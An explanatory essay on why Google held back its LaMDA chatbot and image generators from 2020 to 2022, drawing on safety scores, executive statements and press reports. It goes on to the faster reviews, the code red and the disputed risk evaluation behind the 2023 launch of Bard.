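# Google's withholding of the LaMDA chatbot and its reversal after ChatGPT

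## What Google built and what it kept from the public, 2020 to 2022

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, is a chatbot model that Google first showed in May 2021. For the next year and a half, almost nobody outside the company could use it. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a much smaller company, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Within four months Google opened Bard, a public chatbot whose first version ran on LaMDA. The episode matters beyond Google as a case of unilateral restraint, because Google held back a working product without any agreement that its rivals would do the same.

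A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the end of the text and repeating the process. A chatbot is a model of this kind that takes in the conversation so far and produces the next reply. LaMDA and ChatGPT both use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer processes many words together and learns how they relate to one another before it predicts the next. According to *LaMDA*, the company's announcement of the model, Google also open-sourced the design, so anyone could build on it.

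A company with a working model can stop at several points short of releasing it to everyone. It can publish a paper, so that other researchers learn the method but outsiders can't try the model. It can stage a demonstration using conversations it has picked. It can invite testers, or run a limited public test with a waiting list and a narrow choice of tasks. The last step is a general release, which lets anyone enter any prompt. Withholding means having a working system and deciding not to take that last step. Google withheld all four of the systems below until after ChatGPT came out, though to different degrees.

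| System | Output | Announced | Widest access before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Conversation | January 2020 | Published paper |
| LaMDA | Conversation | May 2021 | Limited public test (AI Test Kitchen, from August 2022) |
| Imagen | Images | May 2022 | Limited public test (a cut-down form in AI Test Kitchen, November 2022) |
| Parti | Images | June 2022 | Published paper |

### Meena and LaMDA

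Google announced the chatbot Meena on 28 January 2020. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) described a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations, 8.5 times as much text as OpenAI had used for GPT-2, a leading model of the day. To test Meena, the team had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second criterion was meant to catch replies such as "I don't know", which make sense in almost any conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people, and the older chatbots in the comparison scored much lower.

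In early 2020, Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of the difficulties with safety and bias. Google was still weighing whether to share the trained model with other researchers, and might do so "in the coming months".

The team then added data and computing power and renamed the project LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented it in May 2021 at I/O, the company's annual developer conference. He played two recorded conversations in which the model answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared these examples only days before, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023. In its text of the speech, Google (2021) looked forward to adding conversation features to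 Google Assistant, Search and Workspace, but gave no date.

In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues published the full technical account, *LaMDA*. It described a family of models with between 2 billion and 137 billion parameters, the largest about fifty times the size of Meena. Google had trained the largest model on 1.56 trillion words, using 1,024 of its own specialised chips for almost 58 days. According to the paper, LaMDA drafts several candidate replies, filters out those it classes as unsafe, checks claims against outside sources, and picks the highest-ranked reply from those that remain. Rival laboratories could now read these details, but the public still could not use LaMDA.

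Google did give some people access to LaMDA. Pichai (2022) told the next I/O conference that the company had opened it to "thousands of Googlers", whose testing had reduced the number of inaccurate and offensive replies. A few outsiders also got access by invitation. *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that the novelist Robin Sloan, one of several authors who tried a writing assistant derived from LaMDA, found it of little use.

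At the same conference, in May 2022, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that would let the public try the model. Ghahramani (2022), in *Understanding the world through language*, wrote that Google would open the app to "small groups of people gradually". The rollout began on 25 August 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022), and people had to request access. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* reported that the app opened first to Android users in the United States, and that iPhone users were to follow some weeks later.

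People admitted to AI Test Kitchen got three guided exercises rather than an open chatbot. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA described it. In another, it broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation only about dogs, and if the user brought up cricket, in Pichai's example, the model turned the conversation back to dogs. When the app reached New Zealand in October, Google (2022) warned, "These aren't finished products," and said its filters had reduced but not eliminated the risk of harmful output. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google would use the ratings to improve later products. AI Test Kitchen went further than the 2021 demonstration, but it restricted both who could talk to LaMDA and what they could talk about, so users could not get help with a letter or a piece of code.

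### Imagen and Parti

Google's image generators, Imagen and Parti, followed a similar course in 2022, but more quickly and with blunter statements about release. Both turn a written description into a picture. Google's *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* explains that Imagen starts from a pattern of random dots and converts it into an image, whereas Parti builds an image as a sequence of codes, much as a language model builds a sentence from words.

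Neither system lagged behind its rivals. A standard measure of image generators compares the statistics of their pictures with those of real photographs, and a lower score is better. Google Research's project page, *Imagen*, gives Imagen a score of 7.27 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator from the same spring, 10.39. Parti reached 7.23 a month later. These are Google's own comparisons, and a single score is a poor guide to how useful a tool is, but they make it hard to argue that Google withheld the generators because they were worse.

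Google Research wrote that it had "decided not to release code or a public demo", citing possible misuse and the stereotypes that the model had absorbed from pictures and text on the web. In June 2022, Yu, Xu and colleagues announced a similar decision for "our models, code or data at this time" in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, their paper on Parti. They called Parti a research prototype and ruled out using it to make images of people. Google wrote on Parti's launch site that there would be no public release "without further safeguards in place", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Parti is Google’s other text-to-image generator that can ‘accurately reflect world knowledge’*. The phrase does not specify which safeguards would be sufficient.

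Yu and colleagues also acknowledged in the Parti paper that their most striking pictures came from long trial and error with the prompts. Since the public could not try the model, they walked readers through one such session, including the failures. They did release the more than 1,600 test prompts they had written to measure Parti, so other laboratories could test their own generators on the same prompts.

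OpenAI also limited access to its models at this point. The Decoder reported when Imagen appeared that OpenAI was admitting about 1,000 testers a month to DALL-E 2. Some years earlier, OpenAI had at first kept GPT-2 from the general public because it feared mass-produced deceptive text. In the spring of 2022 the two companies differed only slightly in how much access they gave, but OpenAI was letting outsiders in every month.

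### The requests that Google refused

People inside Google argued over the chatbot for a long time, though the company's public statements read as if it had one settled view. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, had started the chatbot as a side project while working on YouTube, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, joined him later. Both wanted people outside Google to use it. The fullest account of what they asked for is the investigation that Fox Business republished, but it relies heavily on unnamed sources, and neither man gave its reporters an interview.

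The earliest request came from the Meena team, which proposed a limited release of the chatbot. OpenAI had done something similar when it gave a version of GPT-2 only to researchers. Google's leadership rejected the proposal, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's 2018 AI Principles on safety and fairness. This part of the account has a named witness, Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020 and whom Adiwardana and Luong thank in their announcement.

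From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get the model into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team began experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives did not approve the public demonstration that the two researchers wanted next. Other employees had for years sent memos proposing chat functions for the search engine, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a January 2023 Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

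Google did not dispute the refusals in its reply to the investigation in Fox Business. A spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, that the company had blocked wider releases for various reasons over the years, and that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day. I therefore see no reason to doubt the outline of the story, though the details of who refused whom come from one side.

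De Freitas and Shazeer began preparing to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 they incorporated Character Technologies, whose product, Character.AI, lets users create and talk to chatbots that play characters such as Socrates or a psychologist. Shazeer later said of their reasoning, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup." The LaMDA paper, published in January 2022, has a footnote beside both names indicating that they did the work while at Google.

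### Blake Lemoine and the releases Google may have planned

The public learned of LaMDA mostly through a different employee, Blake Lemoine, an engineer who published conversations with the model in June 2022 and said that it had become sentient. Google put him on leave (Prater, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, 2022) and dismissed him on 22 July. The company said that he had broken its policies and that his claims were "wholly unfounded" (Reuters, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient*, 2022). It also said that LaMDA had been through "11 distinct reviews" (Engadget, *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

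The transcript is weak evidence for the claim. Lemoine (2022) explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own prompts, though never the model's replies. The larger problem is that Google had trained LaMDA to continue human dialogue, and people who are asked about their feelings generally say they have some. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whom Google had earlier fired, made much the same point, writing that these systems model how people express intent.

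Lemoine has also given two accounts of launches that Google considered and dropped. In the first, which Fox Business reported, Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it after his conclusions had begun to stir controversy inside the company. In the second, the launch was to come later that year. The Philadelphia Inquirer, citing Lemoine, reported that Google planned to release LaMDA fully to the general public at the end of 2022. In a 2023 interview with Futurism, he said that Google had been "on the verge of releasing something in the fall of 2022" and dropped it partly because of safety concerns he had raised.

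Both accounts could be true, since a company can shelve one launch and plan another. But both depend on Lemoine's word, and in both his own objections help stop the release. He was also on leave from June and out of the company from late July, so he is unlikely to have seen an autumn launch being cancelled first-hand. It seems safest to conclude from his accounts only that people at Google were discussing a wider release in the first half of 2022, which fits with the announcement of AI Test Kitchen that May. If he is right about the autumn launch, Google was much closer to a general release than its public statements suggested.

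### Thirty-four months

Google announced Meena on 28 January 2020, 34 months and two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That gap overstates Google's lead, because Meena was a small model by the standards of 2022, and opening it to the public would not have produced ChatGPT almost three years early. LaMDA makes a fairer comparison. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, which is of the same order as the 175 billion in GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. Google first demonstrated LaMDA about 18 months before ChatGPT's release.

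Google kept publishing research throughout this period while holding back products. The transformer was already public, and the Meena and LaMDA papers gave model sizes, training data and methods. The Imagen team announced its main finding, that a language model trained only on text is surprisingly good at guiding an image generator, on the same page where it declined to release the generator. This openness had limits. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, said the company fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Google disputed that it had fired her and said the research was not rigorous enough, but it continued to publish papers on how to build the models.

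In a November 2022 interview that O'Brien reported, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, defended the company's policy of publishing AI research while limiting public access to the tools built from it. The interview took place four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Asked about letting people generate material in bulk without controls, he answered "not at this stage" and said it would not be responsible for Google to be the one driving that. He said he found the excitement over OpenAI's image generator "a little bit annoying", given how much of the technology Google had developed, and pointed out that Google was a leader in publishing AI research that others could build on.

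## Why Google held back: safety, reputation, quality and advertising revenue

Ghahramani objected in November 2022 that an uncontrolled release would not be responsible. Others at Google, and several former employees, gave different reasons for the company's caution. The reasons amount to five explanations, and the differences matter because some would stop applying as soon as a rival succeeded.

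Google may have withheld LaMDA to protect users and society from harm, such as dangerous advice or mass-produced propaganda. It may also have wanted to protect its reputation and limit its legal liability. A chatbot that praised Hitler would embarrass the company even if it persuaded nobody. Google may have set a high bar for accuracy because people use its search engine to find correct information. It may also have been protecting its income from search advertising, which a flawless chatbot would threaten even more than a flawed one. Finally, the delay may have been more a misjudgment than a decision to be cautious, if executives failed to see how much people would want such a product.

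A single wrong answer from a chatbot can raise concerns about safety, reputation and quality at once. If a parent asks how much of a medicine is safe for a small child and the chatbot confidently names a dose that is too high, the child may be harmed, the parent may sue Google, and newspapers may print the exchange. A search company might also reject the product simply because the answer is wrong, even if nobody acted on it. An executive who refused to launch because of that answer could sincerely cite any of these concerns, and outsiders could not tell which one had led to the decision. Google's own rules for LaMDA mixed these concerns too. In the appendix to the LaMDA paper, Google put medical advice on the same list of forbidden output as slurs and instructions for violence, with no exception for correct advice.

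### What people at Google said, and when

Statements from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 are useful because Google did not yet have to explain why it had fallen behind. Most of them concern harm. Two Google vice presidents wrote in 2021 that minimizing the risks of misuse was their "highest priority" in creating technologies like LaMDA, according to Fox Business. In October 2022 Google gave "a great responsibility to get this right" as its reason for introducing AI Test Kitchen. Ghahramani's interview is more useful than either because he was answering a question about public access, although he was still an executive defending company policy to a reporter. He also told O'Brien that Google had a stake in "information quality", so the concern with accuracy predates ChatGPT as well.

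Google's executives instead emphasized reputation in December 2022, when employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported their answers, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reproduces a long extract. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the company was moving more conservatively than a small startup because it faced much more "reputational risk". Pichai said an error would do Google more harm because people have to trust the answers they get from it. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* explained that a misbehaving chatbot could therefore make people doubt Google's search results too. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT because of* gave a similar account, but both articles rely on CNBC, so neither is independent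 evidence of what was said.

Besides reputation, Dean cited factual errors as the important problem for anything resembling search, and bias, toxicity and safety as the important problems elsewhere. He said the technology was not ready for a broad rollout. That same month James Manyika, another senior executive, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). All three men had an interest in presenting a delay as prudence. This makes Dean's frankness about reputation more believable, since talking about protecting the public would have been more flattering.

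Nemade, the former product manager, has explained this caution in two ways. In the Fox Business account, he attributed Google's refusal to release Meena to the AI Principles. But in October 2023, Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reported that Nemade thought the main obstacles were worries about publicity and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users goaded Tay into supporting Hitler and calling for a race war, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Some Google employees were already worried about a repeat while Meena was still secret.

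The two versions are compatible. Google adopted the AI Principles in 2018 after staff protested against its work on military drones and the public objected to Duplex, a demonstration in which an AI system phoned restaurants without disclosing that it was a bot. Bad publicity therefore helped shape the company's safety rules from the start. But Nemade worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he is a good witness to the refusal to release Meena and a weaker one to decisions made in 2022.

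Shazeer, who had wanted to launch the chatbot and left when he could not, said in 2023 that large companies worry about products that can say anything and weigh what they might lose against what they might gain. This seems the most useful testimony from inside Google because it explains why a company would withhold a product it believed in. A modest risk is enough to stop a launch if the expected gain is small.

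Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that the company had "messed up" by underinvesting after its researchers published the transformer. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he added that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". These are separate failings, since fear of a chatbot's mistakes is a reason to hold back a finished product, while underinvestment suggests that executives did not expect the product to matter much. Brin's admission counts in his favor, though Google had largely caught up by then, so he risked little by making it.

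Pichai gave his fullest account in April 2026, on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He said the internal version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google could not possibly have released it. The company had no version trained end to end with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to make a model's answers more acceptable. He also thought that years of measuring search quality had given Google a higher standard, and that the value of a public chatbot had not been "fully obvious". In this answer, he did not mention advertising or the reputational risk that Dean had emphasized in 2022.

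Pichai had been less definite three years earlier. Shortly after Bard opened, Hard Fork asked him how much of the delay was about safety and how much about the product, and he replied, "It's tough to say" (*Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, 2023). He also suggested that Google had perhaps looked more at where these models go wrong, while users saw their potential. In April 2023 he attributed the delay to the search for "product-market fit", according to Business Today's *Bard vs ChatGPT*.

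The concern about toxicity predated ChatGPT, though. Months before ChatGPT's release, Lemoine had complained of LaMDA's bias against some races and religions, according to Fortune (2022). Google had just fired him, so he had no reason to help the company justify itself. SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023) reports that John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, gave both wrong and toxic output as reasons for Google's hesitation in February 2023.

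### What LaMDA's test scores show

The LaMDA paper is a check on these recollections. Although it is Google's own, the company published it ten months before ChatGPT and could not have written it to excuse the delay.

To measure safety, the researchers used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. LaMDA wrote a reply to each, and three crowd workers checked it against the list of rules. A reply passed if, for every rule, at least two of the three saw no violation. To measure groundedness, they collected 784 replies and, among those that made claims about the world, calculated the percentage whose claims had support in a known, authoritative source. Groundedness differs from truth, since a source can be wrong and an unsupported claim can be right.

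The team then fine-tuned the model, meaning that it trained LaMDA further on a small set of examples that people had rated or corrected. Part of this training taught LaMDA to look up its claims with a search tool before answering. Google reported these results for the largest version:

| Version | Safety | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| After fine-tuning for quality and safety | 94.6% | 67.9% |
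| Finished LaMDA, with the search tool | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Making the model larger had done little for safety by itself. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 84.8% for safety, only about three points below one nearly seventy times as large. Fine-tuning on human ratings helped much more, but the finished LaMDA still gave unsafe replies to 4.8% of the provocative prompts. More than a quarter of its replies with factual claims lacked support. In one published conversation, LaMDA correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then said a few lines later that he had brought back moon rock.

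To compare LaMDA with people, Google asked crowd workers to write their own replies, telling them to be safe and to use search tools where necessary. It plotted their scores on charts without printing the figures, and wrote that its models were "still far from the crowdworkers' performance" on both safety and groundedness. The researchers called the paper a recipe for eventually making versions fit for production. Even De Freitas and Shazeer, who had pushed hardest for a release, put their names to the paper and its frank list of LaMDA's defects.

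The scores show that the defects were real, but not that Google withheld LaMDA because of them. Google did not name a score at which it would release the model, and it did not test a rival's chatbot the same way, so nobody can tell from the paper whether LaMDA was less safe than the ChatGPT of November 2022. The safety score also counts a racial slur and a well-meant health tip as equal failures. The researchers conceded that most of their testers found common problems but missed rare ones, which may be the most serious.

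Pichai's remark about RLHF is consistent with the paper. In RLHF, people rate a chatbot's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that it tends to write answers that score highly. LaMDA's safety filter also relied on predicted ratings, and its developers trained the model further on 800,000 conversation turns that had passed similar checks, but they did not use reinforcement learning. Pichai's remark about toxicity is harder to check because he did not specify which version he saw. The people who tried to provoke LaMDA for the paper were talking to it without its safety filters. His description is plausible if he saw a similar version, but less so if he saw the finished system.

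Withholding LaMDA may also partly explain Google's weakness in human feedback, because a company that waits for a better model before releasing it gives up public feedback that could help improve it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI had spent two years using a crowd of people to give feedback on its models, and that releasing them publicly had given it a real advantage. Shazeer said that engagement at Character.AI rose by more than 30% the first time he applied feedback from users.

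### The conflict with search advertising

Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022. Google earns money from search when people click on the ads beside the results. A chatbot that answers in a few sentences gives people less reason to click on anything and leaves less room for ads. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee running a startup with similar technology, told the reporters that if Google gives the perfect answer to each query, "you won't click on any ads". Presenting a single answer as its own could also increase Google's liability if the answer was harmful or plagiarized, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

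Chatbots did conflict with search advertising, which gave Google a reason to leave its search page alone, but the conflict is a weaker explanation for the whole pattern of withholding. Google refused to open Meena to a few outside researchers in 2020, though doing so would have displaced hardly any searches. It also withheld the image generators Imagen and Parti, which do not compete with search results. The advertising argument comes mostly from competitors, analysts and journalists. No executive who took part in the decisions has endorsed it, but executives would have little reason to admit such a motive, so their silence is not evidence either way. Advertising probably mattered most by making the gain from a chatbot look small or even negative.

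Executives also had reason to doubt that people wanted a chatbot. Meta had released one, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, and Meta's chief AI scientist called it boring, "because it was made safe". Some people at Google did see the possibilities. De Freitas and Shazeer were telling colleagues that chatbots would revolutionize search, and Pichai presented LaMDA in 2021 as a future part of Google's products. If Google misjudged the value of chatbots, it underestimated how large that value was or how soon someone else would demonstrate it.

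### Timnit Gebru and the power of the reviewers

Gebru argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer that Google had been slow because it had no business incentive strong enough to justify risking its reputation. She suggested that Google might take the risk once ChatGPT looked like a threat to its core business. She also denied that the people warning about harm had ever had much power, saying of the ethics staff, "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

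Gebru was hardly a neutral observer after her disputed exit from Google. By her account, it also followed an email she had sent colleagues complaining about the demand to retract her paper. Google said the research lacked rigor, yet its LaMDA paper cites the finished article, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, among its sources on bias. In May 2021 Google promised to double its AI ethics group. By then it had fired Mitchell, who had helped start the Ethical AI team Gebru worked with. O'Brien wrote without qualification that Google had ousted prominent researchers who were examining the technology's risks.

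Reviews did stop releases, which is the obvious reply to Gebru. The clearest case is the refusal to release Meena, and Nemade, who described it, had no stake in the ethics team's reputation. Engineers also complained about the safety process, which they would probably not have done if it had been for show. But by Nemade's account, the refusal came from leadership. The reviewers' objections prevailed while executives had their own reasons to be cautious, and Google later overruled reviewers when it was in a hurry to launch Bard. Gebru and those who disagree with her can therefore both be right about the period before ChatGPT, because the rules had force even though the people who applied them had little power of their own.

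Gebru thought companies were too careless with these models and Shazeer thought Google was too timid, but both explained the delay by saying that the risk to the company was large and the expected gain was small. Since they wanted opposite things from Google, their agreement is stronger evidence for this explanation than another statement from Google's executives would be.

### What a rival's success should have changed

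The five explanations lead to different expectations about what Google would do once another company's chatbot became popular.

| Explanation | Expected response to a rival's success |
|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Keep waiting until the chatbot is safer |
| Reputation and liability | Release it with warnings, since the public now expects errors and delay itself looks bad |
| Accuracy | Keep waiting until the errors are rarer |
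| Search advertising | Release it quickly, before users leave for the rival |
| Failure to see the value | Release it quickly and move staff to the project |

Google opened Bard to users within four months of ChatGPT's release, although Dean had said in December that the technology was not ready for a broad rollout. The company told reporters in the Fox Business investigation that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect. Google's standards for safety and accuracy therefore depended partly on what rivals did. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Lemoine had predicted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google would "bite the bullet" and release LaMDA if a rival's product became a real threat. Nemade was convinced in 2023 that Google would have kept withholding the technology if OpenAI had not forced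 it to act.

One version of the concern about harm survives this test. Ghahramani had said that it would not be responsible for Google "to be the people driving that", and an objection to going first no longer applies once someone else has done so. If people can already get a flawed chatbot from OpenAI, a second one from Google adds less harm than the first. But declining to go first is a much weaker commitment than refusing to release an unsafe product, and it ends as soon as competition begins.

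Reputational risk is the best supported of the five explanations. Dean cited it to his own staff, and Nemade and Shazeer, who worked on the project, described it too. Unlike advertising, it also explains why Google withheld its image generators and refused even a limited release of Meena. The risk fell when ChatGPT arrived, because OpenAI took the first criticism and taught the public to expect mistakes. The LaMDA scores show that the defects behind the risk were real, and many of the researchers and reviewers who objected to them were probably concerned about users rather than bad press. But the record contains no case in which Google kept withholding a chatbot for the public's sake after waiting had begun to harm Google itself.

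## What changed after ChatGPT: the code red, faster reviews and Bard

After ChatGPT came out, Google launched its own chatbot sooner than it otherwise would have, sped up its reviews, and probably lowered part of the standard a product had to meet. Each of these changes can happen without the others, though critics often treat them as a single loss of restraint. A company that puts more people on a project may launch it sooner and still check it as carefully. It may also speed up reviews by clearing queues, without approving anything it would have refused before. A lower standard is more serious, because a product that would have failed a year earlier can then pass.

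### The code red and the launch date

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red", an internal emergency, in response to ChatGPT. Grant and Metz reported that Google was reassigning staff until its May conference to help develop and release new AI products. The staff came from research, Trust and Safety, which works to protect users from harm, and other departments. By January Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Casey Newton, a host of the podcast Hard Fork, understood that many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on meeting a goal related to AI.

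According to the excerpt, Pichai declared the code red. He denied this to Hard Fork in March 2023, though he accepted that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase and agreed that he had asked teams to "move with urgency". His denial concerned who used the label, not the reassignments or the new plans.

Wired reported in 2025 that Google had given a team 100 days to build its answer to ChatGPT. Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and Google opened it to the public on 21 March, 111 days after the release. A 100-day deadline set in mid-December would have fallen in late March, so the team more or less met it.

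It is harder to say when Google would have launched a chatbot without ChatGPT. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line", according to Fortune (2025). He added that the product had not yet reached a level at which people would have accepted it from Google. His estimate fits Lemoine's claim that people at Google were discussing a wider release in 2022. It fits less well with Dean's view in December 2022 that the technology was not ready, or with Nemade's view that Google would have kept withholding it. Pichai has a reason to prefer an account in which Google was about to launch anyway, but even he accepts that OpenAI's release changed the date.

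### The telescope error

Google's first public demonstration of Bard contained a factual mistake. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) promised that testing would make Bard's responses meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". He suggested asking it to explain the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old. When Bard answered such a question in the promotional material, it said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken them in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after the error came to light. Investors were also comparing Bard with the chatbot Microsoft had just announced for its Bing search engine, so the mistake may not explain the whole fall.

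The wrong answer suggests haste, because Google chose the example itself and could have checked it with its own search engine. A single error doesn't show how often Bard was wrong. But it did the kind of damage that Dean and Pichai had warned employees about in December, and Google still opened Bard about six weeks after the error.

### Faster reviews

In January 2023, the New York Times described a slide presentation that laid out Google's plan to speed up reviews. Google had created a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Teams developing AI would also find ways to conduct their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". Altman was a competitor, but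 his reading seems right, because the plan was meant to release products faster. The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks.

Pichai told Hard Fork that the Green Lane was about efficiency. He said that bottlenecks form when many parts of a large company move at once, and that removing them does not weaken the work on privacy and safety. This is a reasonable explanation for speeding up reviews. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported that the company had more than doubled its AI Principles reviews that year, to over 500, and the old process might well have been too slow for that load. But a company can speed up reviews without accepting more risk, and the interviewers did not ask Pichai about the plan to accept more.

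Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, took the same message to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful internal body that included research and safety executives. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a republished New York Times report from April 2023, drew on a recording of Jen Gennai describing the meeting to her staff. Gennai led the responsible innovation team, which reviewed products against the AI Principles. She said Walker told the executives that releasing AI was "the company priority", asked for their concerns and said, "Let's get in line." He told them to fast-track AI projects, and some replied that they would maintain safety standards. Gennai's account of Walker's words is second-hand, but she was at the meeting and was talking to the people who would have to carry out his instruction.

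Bloomberg investigated the effect on staff using internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, in an article republished by Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The workers said managers had told safety and ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. The responsible AI team lost at least three people in January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

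Even before ChatGPT, Google did not put every product through a strict compulsory review. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary in 2023, with exceptions such as research papers, some cloud products and sensitive subjects like biometrics. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, which describes the earlier process, also says that a team "can request" a review before launch. By the end of 2023 Google reported that it was reviewing all generative AI projects. So more products were getting a review, but the reviewers had less time and less power to stop a launch. None of these accounts gives the length of a typical review before or after the change, so it is unknown how much less time they had.

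### The dispute over Bard's risk evaluation

Two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation of Bard in March 2023. Google had announced the product a month earlier and promised to open it "in the coming weeks", so following a recommendation to stop would have meant publicly going back on that promise.

Two people told the New York Times that the reviewers had recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. The same two people said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she had overruled an evaluation that found Bard could cause harm. The two reports were published within weeks of each other and may have relied on some of the same people, so they should not count as fully independent.

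Gennai gave a different account of the same edit. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added further risks and harms. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the expanded analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. Those leaders, she said, approved "a limited experimental launch" with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. In 2025 it told Wired that no team with a role in the launch had advised against it.

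Most of this can be reconciled. Both sides agree that the reviewers wrote an evaluation and that Gennai changed it. She explained that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, which makes most sense if they had done so, and in the statements the two newspapers quoted, she did not deny removing the advice. She could also have added risks to the list while describing some as less severe. Google's 2025 statement may be literally true as well. If the reviewers of an experiment had no say in whether it went ahead, they were not a team with a role in the launch. And if the document that reached senior leaders no longer contained the recommendation, the responsible innovation team had not formally advised against anything.

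Reviewers do make mistakes, and a director is entitled to fix them. Judging whether Gennai's corrections were right would require both versions of the document, which Google has not published. But even if every correction was sound, the rule she cited would let Google limit its reviewers' power by calling a product an experiment, if that label means they may not recommend against its release. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products as long as the company called them experiments.

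### Did the standard fall?

The most direct evidence of a lower standard comes from a meeting Gennai called with her team in December 2022 to discuss the faster pace. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Insurance Journal reports that engineers still had to reach 100% in some of them, such as child safety. But for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that the company might not have to reach 99% and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough for a launch.

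On those numbers, the permitted shortfall in fairness would grow from 1 point to between 15 and 20. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the score, so it can't be converted into a number of biased answers. Gennai was also speaking tentatively, and neither newspaper reported what Bard scored. Her remark shows that the official in charge of the reviews expected to lower the fairness standard for the sake of speed, though not nearly so far as to abandon it, and to keep the child safety standard fixed.

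Google also took precautions with Bard. People in the United States and Britain had to join a waiting list. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) said that Google had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, and that a button would let users check an answer with Google Search. They included an answer in which Bard had got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. A notice in the product warned that Bard was an experiment and would not always be right.

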